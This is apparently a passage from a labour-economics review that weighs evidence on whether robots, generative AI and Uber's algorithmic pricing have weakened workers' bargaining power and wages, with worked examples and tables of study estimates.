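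The union result is the most useful for distinguishing the effects of bargaining from those of demand. In the earlier example, a worker with a bargaining weight of 0.5 lost $5 an hour to the threat of a machine. With a weight of 0.2, she would have lost only $2, and if she earned no more than her outside option, she would have had nothing to lose. If unions raise the bargaining weight, the same threat should cost their members more. There is no reason to expect larger losses for union members from a fall in demand alone, unless demand happened to fall most in unionised jobs. This may have happened in the United States, where many union jobs were in manufacturing and faced import competition at the same time.

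The result on experience is consistent with veterans losing an advantage in bargaining, but higher pay for newcomers could also explain it. Byambasuren describes work by Cavounidis and colleagues on American teamsters in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were about to make their trade obsolete. Young people avoided the occupation, and those who still entered it earned more, as compensation for its poor prospects. If the same thing happens in automatable occupations today, the wage gap between veterans and newcomers will be smaller there, even if veterans have lost nothing.

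Some of the effect that Arnoud attributes to the threat of automation could also come from machines that employers were already using. Households are a poor source of information about what machines a company uses, and an index of automatability measures exposure rather than adoption.

### German workers' share of the marginal euro

Byambasuren estimated markdowns, using the production-function method described earlier, rather than relying on wages alone. Between 1997 and 2018, workers at the average German manufacturing plant received 79 cents of each additional euro they generated, a markdown of about 27 per cent of the wage. At the median plant they received 89 cents. The level is uncertain, since a study Byambasuren cites used different German data and found that workers at the median plant earned more than they brought in.

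Markdowns suit this question better than wages do. If demand for labour falls but employers gain no power, wages and the revenue from an extra worker should fall together, leaving the markdown unchanged. Byambasuren used the robot-exposure design to test whether the markdown changed in Germany, with robot numbers from six other European countries as the outside variation. The main analysis covers only robots in the car industry, because foreign robot numbers for all industries combined predicted German numbers too weakly.

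The estimated average effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the markdown is almost exactly zero, and the margin of error rules out a change of even one percentage point. Byambasuren also split the data by region, union coverage and type of work. Markdowns clearly widened only for workers in routine jobs in East German districts with low union coverage, where one more robot per thousand workers raised them by about 5 percentage points. East Germany has fewer and smaller employers than the West, and other research suggests that East Germans are reluctant to move west. For routine workers in districts with high union coverage, the estimates were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

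The evidence for this effect is thin, even though it appears where one would expect a threat to work, among replaceable people with few other options and little protection. Byambasuren tested twelve combinations of region, union coverage and job type. If robots had no effect in any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent test. Foreign robot numbers also predict German ones less well in this small group of districts. When Byambasuren added robots in other industries, the estimate stayed about the same but was no longer statistically significant under standard errors that allow for shocks shared by districts with similar industries.

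The wage data raise another doubt. If productivity did not change, wages would have to fall by nearly 4 per cent to raise the markdown by 5 points. Byambasuren estimates that these workers' wages fell by 0.5 per cent, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 2.3 per cent. Much of the increase in the markdown must therefore come from an estimated rise in the revenue workers bring in that their pay did not match. That could still be a loss of bargaining power, or it could be the bias discussed earlier, which makes workers at automating plants look more valuable than they are.

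Arnoud found larger effects where unions were strong, while Byambasuren found them where unions were weak. Both could be right, because a strong union has won more for an employer to take back but is also better able to protect those gains. German unions mostly negotiate wages for a whole industry and region, which makes it harder for a single employer to use a robot as leverage against its own staff. American unions usually bargain with individual employers, so a credible plan to automate one plant may be enough to win concessions there.

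### Jobs that paid more than they had to

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates what workers lost when employers did automate. In a simple example, two workers could each earn $20 an hour elsewhere. One's current job pays $20, and the other's pays $27, which includes a rent of $7. If a machine could do either job for $24 an hour, the employer would automate only the one that pays $27. The employer would save $3 and the worker would lose $7. The economy would be $4 worse off, because the machine costs $24 and the worker it frees adds only $20 elsewhere.

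Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether this happened in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country, and estimated how far robots, software and specialised machinery had reduced the labour share in each industry. They then assigned the lost work to groups according to who had held the routine jobs in those industries in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks. When one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average wage fell by about 20 per cent relative to the other group's.

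That 20 per cent includes the effect of lower demand as well as the loss of rents. To separate the two, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared wage losses within each group. They assume that the lowest-paid members earn no rent, so only the fall in demand affects them. If lower demand were the only cause, wages would fall by the same percentage throughout the group. But for every 10 points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of the group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, the fall was about as small as at the bottom, possibly because machines could not do some of the best-paid jobs. After further controls, the extra losses higher up account for about a fifth of the average fall.

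The same pattern could appear without any rents if machines replaced the more skilled members of each group. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore checked whether automation had moved people out of jobs that showed other signs of paying a rent. One sign is that people who lose such a job have to accept much lower pay in their next one. Another is that few people quit, because workers have a reason to hold on to a job that pays a rent, but not to one that pays well only because it is unpleasant.

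| Evidence used | Estimated pay in automated jobs above workers' alternatives |
|---|---|
| Extra wage losses higher up within groups | 37% |
| The same, adjusted for job quality | 28% |
| Pay differences between industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% |
| Pay cuts after losing a job | 20% |
| Rate of moves to another employer | 28% |
| Rate of quits into unemployment | 45% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo settle on a rent of 35 per cent. The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, but all point to a substantial rent. A fall in demand alone would not explain why workers moved out of the jobs that people were least likely to quit.

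These estimates show that workers lost good jobs, which is different from getting a smaller share in the jobs that remain. The model behind them assumes that each job pays a fixed premium, so a worker can lose it only by losing the job. The estimates allow a partial test of this assumption. If the threat of automation had also eroded premiums in surviving jobs, the figure based on wage losses within groups should be larger than those in the last four rows of the table, because it would reflect both effects and they reflect only moves between jobs. At 37 per cent, it is inside the range of the other four. However, its margin of error runs from about 15 to 59 per cent, so the test could have missed a good deal of erosion.

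Acemoglu and Restrepo then added up the effects in a model of the whole economy, in which automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for some groups' work accounts for 42 percentage points and lost rents for 10, so demand matters about four times as much, even in a study designed to find lost rents.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that the loss of rents cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation. This estimate is fragile because the net gain is a small difference between two large numbers. Take a worker who earns $135 and could earn $100 elsewhere. They assume that automating a task cuts its cost by 30 per cent, so the employer saves about $40. The worker loses $35, and the economy gains about $5. If automation cut costs by only 25 per cent, the employer would save about $34 and the economy would lose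 about $1. The 30 per cent comes from research on industrial robots, and they apply it to software and other machinery because they lack separate figures.

### When employer power comes first

Employers' existing power can also affect how much they automate. Azar and colleagues begin with an employer that can attract more workers only by raising everyone's pay. If it pays $20 an hour and a 1 per cent raise brings in 2 per cent more workers, one more worker costs it $30 an hour, $20 for her own wage and $10 for raises to everyone else. A machine that does the same work for $24 an hour is therefore worth buying, even though the worker it replaces earns only $20. Because the employer then needs fewer workers, it can also pay the remaining ones less.

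Azar and colleagues tested whether robots did more harm where a few employers dominated the local labour market. They compared commuting zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of employment concentration in 1990. In the more concentrated zones, the fall in employment caused by robots was about 60 per cent larger and the fall in hourly wages about 35 per cent larger. Unemployment did not rise faster there, because more people stopped looking for work.

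Azar and colleagues found that robots did more harm where employers had more power, which fits a situation in which powerful employers automate up to the technical limit and others stop short of it. Their theory also allows for the opposite result, since a new machine may do more harm in competitive markets if all employers already automate everything that machines can do. No data exist on how many robots employers installed in each zone, so they could not check whether powerful employers bought more. The same number of robots would also do more damage in a town with few employers, because people who lost their jobs would have fewer other places to work.

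This reverse influence complicates any comparison of automated firms with others. If powerful employers automate more, automated firms will have wider markdowns even if automation did nothing to widen them. The link between information technology and markdowns that Kirov and Traina found in US manufacturing is open to this objection. Azar and colleagues guard against a similar problem by holding concentration fixed at its level at the start of their study period.

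They also conclude that a minimum wage could reduce automation where employers have a lot of power. If the law forces the employer in the example to pay everyone $22, one more worker costs only $22, and the $24 machine is no longer worth buying. But a minimum wage would encourage automation if it pushed pay above the cost of the machine.

### From robots to AI

The mechanisms in these studies don't depend on robots, but the research design is harder to transfer to AI. Robots are expensive, and employers in some countries bought them years before employers elsewhere, mostly in a few industries such as car manufacturing. Companies in many countries can start using a new AI model in the same week, so researchers may find no place whose earlier adoption predicts what happens elsewhere. Any shock that coincides with an AI release could also affect all the countries at once. Office software is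 used across industries, so an industry's share of local employment is a poor guide to who is exposed to it.

The strength of the threat may also differ. A factory needs time and money to install a robot, and workers can judge from this whether management is serious. An employer can try an AI system cheaply, and so can easily raise the possibility of replacement in almost any office negotiation. But workers can try the same system, and the threat weakens if they see that the system does their job badly.

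Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures apply only where a machine takes over a task. In their model, a better tool for work people still do does not push anyone out of a high-rent job, so the 35 per cent does not apply to a lawyer who drafts contracts faster with AI. Where AI does replace people, their argument implies that among equally automatable jobs, those with low quit rates should be automated first. They also found some evidence that lost rents were larger early in the period, as if employers had started with the tasks where they could save most. By 2016, college graduates had lost far fewer tasks than other workers, but a similar amount of rent per automated task. Graduate jobs may therefore still have many of their rents, which AI could remove.

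## Wages and job moves in occupations exposed to generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public all at once, on 30 November 2022, so economists have few late adopters to use as a comparison. Most have instead compared occupations, asking whether pay and job moves changed more after that date where a language model could do much of the work. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) made this comparison for six American industry groups that rely heavily on office work, including finance, information and professional services. They found that pay in exposed occupations fell relative to pay in other occupations, and that workers changed employers less often. They conclude that employers have gained power to set wages, but their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence for lower pay.

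### Comparing occupations within a firm

The exposure score comes from earlier work by Eloundou and colleagues and runs from zero to one. It covers only language models and is based solely on what the job involved before ChatGPT, so later changes in pay cannot affect it. Most employees in these industries have scores of around 0.55, and a smaller group has scores close to zero.

Azar and colleagues used two datasets. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an official survey of employers, gives median hourly pay and employment for 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025. The second dataset comes from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and professional profiles. It runs to June 2026 and covers about 1.7 million small groups of workers, each in one occupation at one firm in one metropolitan area.

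Because résumés rarely state salaries, Revelio estimates the starting pay of each new position from job advertisements, salary-sharing websites, visa applications and a household survey, taking account of the firm, job title, location and seniority. Azar and colleagues checked these estimates against the wages employers posted in job advertisements.

For the Revelio data, they fitted an equation of this form:

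log pay = the group's usual level + firm effect + city effect + β × AI exposure + θ × suitability for remote work

The firm and city effects change every year. Suppose a bank employs analysts with a score of 0.8 and security guards with a score of 0.2. If higher interest rates lead the bank to freeze everyone's pay, the firm effect absorbs the freeze. Only a change in the analysts' pay relative to the guards' counts towards β. Azar and colleagues estimated β for each year relative to 2022, and in 2026 it was −0.266. Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure score about 0.43 higher than workers at the 10th, so their relative pay fell by 1 − e^(−0.266 × 0.43), or about 10.8 per cent.

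Azar and colleagues control for remote work because many jobs that a language model could help with can also be done from home, and the pandemic changed how employers organised those jobs. They measured each occupation's share of remote job advertisements before ChatGPT and let its effect on pay vary from year to year. Leaving this control out hardly changes the result.

Interest rates are harder to rule out. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a larger fall in job advertisements in exposed occupations, but it began early enough in 2022 that rising interest rates fit the timing better than ChatGPT does. The firm effect removes the impact of higher rates on a company as a whole, but not uneven effects across its occupations, as would happen if higher rates led the bank to stop recruiting analysts while it still needed guards.

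Azar and colleagues therefore also compared people who share an occupation code but do different detailed jobs within it, which removes the effect of any national slump in, say, programming. In the strictest version, they also removed the effects of shocks to an occupation within a particular firm or city. The estimated fall in starting pay grew by half or more. This is good evidence that a general slump in exposed occupations does not explain the fall, although it comes only from occupation codes that contain several detailed jobs with different exposure scores.

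Pay in exposed and unexposed jobs moved in parallel from 2018 to 2022, which also supports the design. But with yearly data and 2022 as the baseline, an effect of ChatGPT and a delayed effect of the 2022 interest rate rises would both first appear in 2023. About three fifths of the fall in job moves that Azar and colleagues report for 2026 had already appeared in 2023, which is fast for a technology that firms had barely started to use. Changes in workers' and employers' expectations could explain that speed, but so could higher interest rates.

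### Lower pay and fewer moves

The table shows how outcomes changed at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to the 10th.

| Outcome | Data | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | Official survey | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | Revelio | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | Revelio | −10.8% |
| Yearly rate of moves to another employer, 2023–26 | Revelio | −2.8 percentage points |
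| Yearly rate of leaving without a new job within 90 days, 2023–26 | Revelio | −0.2 points, not statistically significant |
| Employment, 2023–25 | Official survey | No detectable change |

Starting pay probably fell more than median pay because an employer can lower its next offer without cutting anyone's current wage. Changes in new recruits' education, experience, gender or race explain little of the fall. All these figures are relative to pay in unexposed jobs, so exposed workers did not necessarily take pay cuts. If pay rose by 8 per cent in unexposed jobs and by 3 per cent in exposed ones, the study would report a fall of nearly 5 per cent.

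Before ChatGPT, almost 10 in every 100 workers moved directly to another employer each year. A drop of 2.8 moves per 100 workers is 28.8 per cent of that average. Changing employers is one of the main ways people get raises. Exposed workers may be moving less because they get fewer offers. They may also be turning offers down, since someone who expects AI to shrink the occupation might not want to be the newest person at another firm. In both cases, their current employer has less reason to fear losing them.

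The finding of "no detectable change" in employment is compatible with a large fall. The central estimate is a fall of about 11 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about a tenth. Other data make a large fall less likely. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research finds that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable. The résumé data also show no increase in people leaving without another job, but a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing those who leave. That would also leave fewer vacancies for people at other firms to move to.

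By 2026, relative starting pay had fallen most in junior positions, by 7.5 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent in mid-level ones. The 1.8 per cent fall in senior positions was not statistically significant. The fall in junior positions affected every age group, including people over 40.

The headline fall of 10.8 per cent is larger than the fall at any of the three levels. The samples and weights differ, which could explain some of the discrepancy. Exposed groups may also have begun to hire a larger share of their recruits at lower ranks. Average starting pay would then fall by more than pay at any given rank, and 10.8 per cent would overstate the loss to a worker applying for the same position as before.

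Job moves fell at every level of seniority and in every age group, but senior staff had no detectable loss of starting pay. Their pay may react later, or their employers may have gained power they have yet to use. Senior staff are also expensive to replace, which could protect their pay even when rivals make fewer offers.

### How much depends on the weights

In the official data, the size of the pay effect depends heavily on how jobs are weighted. Azar and colleagues gave extra weight to jobs whose exposure is unusual for their type. Most office jobs have high exposure scores, for example, so an office job with a low score gets more weight than its number of employees alone would give it. This weighting makes the exposed and unexposed groups more alike in other respects, but it also means that a few unusual jobs can strongly influence the result.

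Median pay fell by an average of 4.6 per cent over 2023–25 with these weights, but the estimate for the same difference in exposure is about 1.3 per cent without them. A different weighting formula gives nearly 7 per cent, with a much wider margin of error. In the résumé data, counting every group of workers equally, whatever its size, reduces the average fall in starting pay from 5.8 to about 2.5 per cent. Large firms account for part of this difference, since the effect on pay was more than twice as big at firms with over 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50.

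The Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of responses in each release of the official survey, so California EDD's *OEWS Wages* warns that the figures are less likely to capture year-to-year changes. The BLS has also said that the published estimates are not designed for comparisons over time. The gap in median pay was 6.7 per cent in 2024 and 4.9 per cent in 2025, but the difference is well within the margin of error and is weak evidence of a real change.

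The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Azar and colleagues found a relative fall in pay in every version of their analysis, including one that used only wages stated in job advertisements.

### From resignations to markdowns

To test whether employers had gained power, Azar and colleagues estimated the separation elasticity, which measures how strongly departures respond to pay. A firm that is losing people may raise pay to keep them, so a simple comparison of pay and departures would be misleading. The researchers needed pay differences that had other causes.

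Azar and colleagues used each firm's general generosity to predict its pay. A company that pays its accountants more than other firms would pay the same people usually pays its programmers well too. They split occupations into two random halves, used the firm's pay policy in one half to predict pay in the other, and checked how departures varied with predicted pay. This works only if generosity towards accountants affects programmers' decisions to leave solely through the programmers' own pay. If generous firms also offer better managers or more secure jobs, some of the effect of these on departures will be wrongly attributed to pay. Randomised pay offers would avoid that problem.

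For the most exposed fifth of workers, the elasticity was −5.158 before ChatGPT and −2.947 afterwards. A 1 per cent raise used to reduce departures by about 5 per cent and now reduces them by about 3. Azar and colleagues converted these numbers into markdowns in two steps:

firm's labour supply elasticity = 2 × size of the separation elasticity

markdown = 1 ÷ firm's labour supply elasticity

The doubling assumes that higher pay attracts recruits as strongly as it retains staff. If a 1 per cent raise lowers the leaving rate by 5.158 per cent and increases hiring by 5.158 per cent, the workforce eventually grows by about 10.316 per cent. The assumption has some logic, because one firm's recruit has often just left another firm, but it requires a stable labour market in which hiring and departures balance. That balance is doubtful when employers may be cutting back on recruitment because of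 AI.

The second step assumes that the employer pays everyone in a job the same rate and chooses the rate that maximises its profit. At a wage of $20 an hour and an elasticity of 10.316, attracting one more worker requires raises for existing staff that cost $20 ÷ 10.316, or $1.94 an hour in total. The firm stops hiring when an extra worker brings in $21.94 an hour, so the markdown is 9.7 per cent of the wage. After ChatGPT, the elasticity is 5.893, the raises cost $3.39, and the markdown is 17.0 per cent.

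Azar and colleagues call the conversion illustrative. It can fail if workers bargain, if firms pay extra to motivate people, if coworkers expect equal pay, or if some workers care more about other features of the job. An employer that could pay less but chooses not to would appear in these numbers as having already cut wages.

The most exposed fifth is also not typical. The table applies the same conversion to all five groups. The last column shows how far the wider markdown would have lowered pay if the revenue from an extra worker had stayed the same.

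| Exposure group | Separation elasticity, before → after | Markdown, before → after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | −1.87 → −1.36 | 26.7% → 36.9% | −7.4% |
| Second | −2.00 → −1.32 | 25.0% → 37.9% | −9.4% |
| Third | −2.29 → −1.44 | 21.9% → 34.8% | −9.6% |
| Fourth | −2.65 → −1.62 | 18.9% → 30.9% | −9.2% |
| Most exposed fifth | −5.16 → −2.95 | 9.7% → 17.0% | −6.2% |

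Departures became less sensitive to pay in every group, including the one least exposed to AI, so part of the change probably has another cause. The "before" period includes 2021 and 2022, when employers were competing hard for staff. Azar and colleagues cite research which found that low-paid workers' job moves became more sensitive to pay in that tight market. A return to normal after 2022 would make employers look more powerful in every group.

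Whether exposed workers lost more ground than others depends on the measure. In the most exposed fifth, the elasticity fell furthest and the markdown grew by 75 per cent, the largest proportional increase. But the markdown started so low that it rose by only 7.3 percentage points, the smallest increase of the five groups. Under the formula, wider markdowns should have reduced pay least in the most exposed fifth, so they cannot explain why pay in exposed occupations fell relative to pay in the others. If the conversion is right, the work itself must have become relatively less valuable to employers.

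### Weaker demand or stronger employers

Azar and colleagues similarly warn that the changes in job moves and elasticities could have occurred without any separate increase in employers' power. Firms may want less of the work that AI can do or have become choosier about whom they hire, or workers may find it hard to move into less exposed occupations. The estimates cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, all of which leave workers with worse outside options.

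The employer's profit could help tell these causes apart, as with the $2 pay cut in the first wage example, but résumés don't report it. Profit would fall if the work had lost value and rise if only the worker's outside option had got worse.

Workers who list AI skills in their profiles start on 8 to 9 per cent more pay than otherwise similar recruits. Yet exposure reduced starting pay more than twice as much in groups where someone listed AI skills as in groups where nobody did. These are only correlations, and listing a skill is not the same as using AI at work. But they show how researchers who compare individual workers could find a gain from AI in an occupation where pay is falling.

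### Why Danish chatbot users earned the same as non-users

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, compared users with non-users. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. They then linked the answers to monthly government records of earnings and hours up to June 2024.

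Earnings, hours and hourly wages changed in the same way for people who used chatbots and people who did not. The margins of error rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent in either direction, but for single occupations they generally rule out only effects larger than about 6 per cent.

Because people choose whether to use a chatbot, Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with similar workers whose employers did not. Chatbot use was 83 per cent in the first group and 47 per cent in the second. Similar firms often had quite different policies, so the comparison is a fairly good substitute for an experiment. It also showed no effect on pay.

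Part of the reason is that the productivity gains are small. Users reported saving 2.8 per cent of their working time, and Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings. At those rates, a 2.8 per cent gain in productivity would raise pay by less than 0.2 per cent.

This is convincing evidence that using a chatbot did not change a Danish worker's pay relative to a colleague's. It says much less about bargaining power, because people in the same occupation share much of their outside option. An accountant's fallback is usually a job at another firm, and what that firm offers depends on how many accountants it wants, whether or not this particular one uses a chatbot. Under the Nash rule, with bargaining weight s, the changes in pay are:

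user: s × change in the value of her work + (1 − s) × change in the outside option

non-user: (1 − s) × change in the outside option

Subtracting non-users' pay changes from users' cancels out any change in the outside option they share. Suppose s, the worker's share of the surplus, is 0.2, the chatbot makes a user's work worth $1 more an hour, and the whole occupation's outside option falls by $3. The user's pay falls by $2.20 and the non-user's by $2.40. The comparison would show that chatbots raised pay by 20 cents, although everyone in the occupation lost more than $2. The Austrian reforms give reason to doubt that wages follow every kind of outside option this closely, but the comparison misses the shared loss whatever its size.

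Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces where many people used chatbots with workplaces where few did. They found no difference in employment, total wages or the share of staff who stayed. This comparison would detect a loss that spreads from users to their immediate colleagues, but not a fall in rival firms' offers, because workers at both kinds of workplace could apply to the same rivals.

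They also asked people whether chatbots had affected their earnings, and almost everyone, including non-users, said no. Workers would notice a pay cut, but they could hardly know that they had missed out on a job offer or a larger raise.

The Danish and American results can therefore both be right. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because the Danish records end two years before the résumé data, and the American effect on starting pay was much smaller in 2024 than in 2026. Timing cannot explain all of it, since the official American survey already showed its largest gap in 2024. Denmark may also differ from the United States, although most workers in the Danish sample negotiate with their employer every year, so their pay could have responded.

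Comparing occupations has the opposite weakness. It can detect a loss shared by a whole occupation, but it also picks up anything else that affected that occupation. It can also understate the loss, because accountants who apply for less exposed jobs push down pay there too, which narrows the pay gap between the occupations.

### The Apollo study and its critics

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a widely reported study from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured exposure with the Anthropic Economic Index, which records the tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude models, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5. Edlich and Slok report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, which Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be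 lower pay* (2026) describes as growth 6.7 percentage points lower than in less exposed fields. Like Azar and colleagues, they found no detectable effect on employment.

Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the productivity gains from AI by holding down pay, but their evidence is thin. Only 11 occupations were in the highly exposed group, according to CNBC coverage relayed by 凤凰网. The largest declines, 24.3 per cent for service workers and 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter, must therefore each be based on only a few occupations. If employers were keeping the gains, profit margins should also have risen, but Slok concedes that they have not yet risen outside the largest technology companies, according to TNW's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*.

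Pay data for individual occupations are noisy. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by 6.1 per cent for computer programmers and by 1.5 per cent for medical transcriptionists, both highly exposed, according to an earlier report by 凤凰网. It fell by 52 per cent for radio announcers and disc jockeys, who have low exposure, and rose by 17.5 per cent for administrative law judges, who could use AI for about 30 per cent of their tasks. The fall for announcers seems more likely to reflect a change in which jobs the survey covered than a real halving of pay in two years.

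Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute told CNBC that AI could well reduce demand for some jobs and put pressure on pay, but that Apollo's sample is too small for a persuasive conclusion. He also objects to the comparison itself. If AI makes software cheaper, companies may spend the savings elsewhere and hire other kinds of workers, whose pay then rises. Programmers would fall behind even if their own pay had not changed. This objection applies equally to Azar and colleagues, despite their much larger sample. Another possible explanation, mentioned in the same coverage, is that the technology industry hired too many people during the pandemic and demand for programmers then slumped. Azar and colleagues partly address this by making comparisons within a single occupation, but Apollo does not address it.

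Acemoglu is not yet convinced that AI has affected wages, and says many occupations hardly use specialised AI tools so far. But he thinks evidence of harm to entry-level jobs is growing. That fits the résumé data, which show losses concentrated among juniors, better than Apollo's claim of an effect across whole occupations.

### Estimates that find wage gains

Vanguard, another investment firm, reached the opposite conclusion from Apollo in late 2025. It found that wages and employment had grown faster over the previous two years in the occupations most exposed to AI, with real wages up by 3.8 per cent, according to an Axios article reprinted in Human Progress' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now*. Vanguard measured exposure using official descriptions of what each job involves, whereas Apollo used records of what people asked Claude to do. Edlich and Slok themselves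 show that existing measures disagree more about highly exposed occupations than about others, so two firms can easily put different jobs in the exposed group.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found no direct link between AI exposure and overall wages, but it did find signs of pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience. In exposed fields such as computer systems design, jobs were disappearing while wages rose, especially for experienced workers, according to the summary in JobRipper's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026).

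Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if the share of junior workers falls. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors at $20 an hour and ten seniors at $40, so average pay is $30. If it stops replacing juniors and five of them leave, the average rises to $33.33. The remaining juniors may well be in a weaker position than before, because they have fewer entry-level openings to move to. Studies that follow starting pay by rank avoid mistaking this change in staffing for a raise, which is one reason to put more weight on the estimates by seniority from Azar and colleagues than on average wages in exposed industries.

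Experienced workers could also have gained real bargaining power. If AI takes over what juniors learned from textbooks but still needs someone with judgement to direct it, firms will compete harder for people with that judgement. The economist David Autor argues that exposure alone cannot predict changes in pay, because they depend on which part of the job the technology takes over. He and Neil Thompson compared two occupations that computers transformed over the past 40 years. The number of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent, but their pay rose by 39 per cent, because the work that remained was more specialised. The number of inventory clerks grew by 175 per cent and their pay fell by 13 per cent, because computers made the job easier for newcomers. An exposure score would have put both occupations in the same group, and averaging their pay changes would have hidden the fact that pay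 rose in one and fell in the other.

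## Pay records from ride-hailing and delivery platforms

For every trip, ride-hailing and delivery platforms record what the customer paid, what the driver received and how long the job took. A researcher with access to these records can see how the platform and the driver divided the money, whereas economists who study offices and factories have to estimate what an hour of someone's work brings in. On many platforms, software also sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and the records show what happens to pay when it is set this way.

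### What a trip record can measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Take rate | Platform's share of the customer's payment | How platform and driver divide the fare |
| Pay per engaged hour | Pay ÷ time from accepting a job to finishing it | The price of the time the platform pays for |
| Pay per hour online | Pay ÷ all time logged in and available | What a driver would compare with another job |
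| Unpaid waiting | Share of online time without a job | Who bears the cost when there are too few customers |
| Predictability | How well past trips forecast pay for new ones | Whether drivers know enough to choose between offers |

The two hourly figures differ because platforms and drivers disagree about what counts as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays them only for driving to the pickup and for the trip. Having an extra driver available costs the platform almost nothing and shortens passengers' waits, but the driver loses time and often fuel while waiting.

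The take rate is the platform's share of the fare, which can differ from its share of the surplus. Suppose a passenger pays £20 and the driver gets £15, a take rate of 25 per cent. If the driver's fuel and time are worth £13 and the platform's other costs are £3, the surplus is £4 and each side gets £2. If other jobs then get worse, so that the driver's fuel and time are worth only £11, the take rate is still 25 per cent, but the driver has more to lose by leaving. Changes in the take rate are evidence about bargaining power only if costs and outside options have stayed about the same.

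### An audit of Uber through data access requests

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, obtained trip records for Uber drivers in the UK without needing Uber's consent. People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, requested this data for 258 drivers, who had completed over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The files included passengers' fares, which Uber had stopped showing to drivers and forbids them to ask passengers about.

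Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed commission, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and had extended it to the rest of the UK by that summer. Software now sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, using the location, the time and other factors, some of which Uber does not disclose.

In the year after the change, average pay per hour online fell 14 per cent, from £22.20 the year before to £19.06, after adjusting for inflation but before drivers' costs. Pay per engaged hour fell only 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Dividing one measure by the other suggests that the paid share of drivers' online time fell from about 60 to 53 per cent, so roughly four fifths of the loss came from more time spent waiting. A study that counted only engaged time as working time, as Uber does, would have missed most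 of the loss.

Dynamic pricing may not have caused the extra waiting. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many newcomers, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

The averages also mix people who joined at different times. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, pay per hour online fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike the earlier ones, are not adjusted for inflation. Pay per hour fell for 93 of the drivers and rose for 21.

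### How a stable average take rate can hide a change

The audit supports Uber's claim that its average cut had not changed, since the mean take rate was still 25 per cent after dynamic pricing. But the median, the rate on a typical trip, was 29 per cent. Uber kept more than half of some fares, and on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. A few low or negative rates can pull the mean below the median. For example, five trips with take rates of 29, 29, 29, 29 and 9 per cent have a median of 29 and a mean of 25.

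Averaging percentages also ignores the size of the fares. Suppose a driver makes one £10 trip and one £30 trip. With a fixed commission of 25 per cent, Uber keeps £10 of the £40. If it instead keeps 15 per cent of the cheap fare and 35 per cent of the expensive one, the mean is still 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £12. Binns and colleagues found in the records that Uber's percentage rose with the amount a passenger paid per minute.

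The researchers calculated how much Uber kept, before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on trips. This amount rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The paper does not mention adjusting these figures for inflation. British prices rose steeply between the two periods, so the real increase is probably much smaller.

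The year between the periods is missing because Uber's data changed in February 2022, just as the company was changing its contracts to comply in part with the Supreme Court ruling. The passenger fare column stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and the commission charges disappeared. The comparison therefore covers the introduction of both the new contracts and dynamic pricing, and the earlier period includes the pandemic. Access requests give outsiders a company's own figures, but the company decides what it records and can change this without telling anyone.

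The drivers had also volunteered for a scheme run by a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most of the roughly 100,000 drivers in the UK. This is a bigger problem for estimates of pay levels than for estimates of how the same drivers' pay changed, unless drivers joined because their pay was falling.

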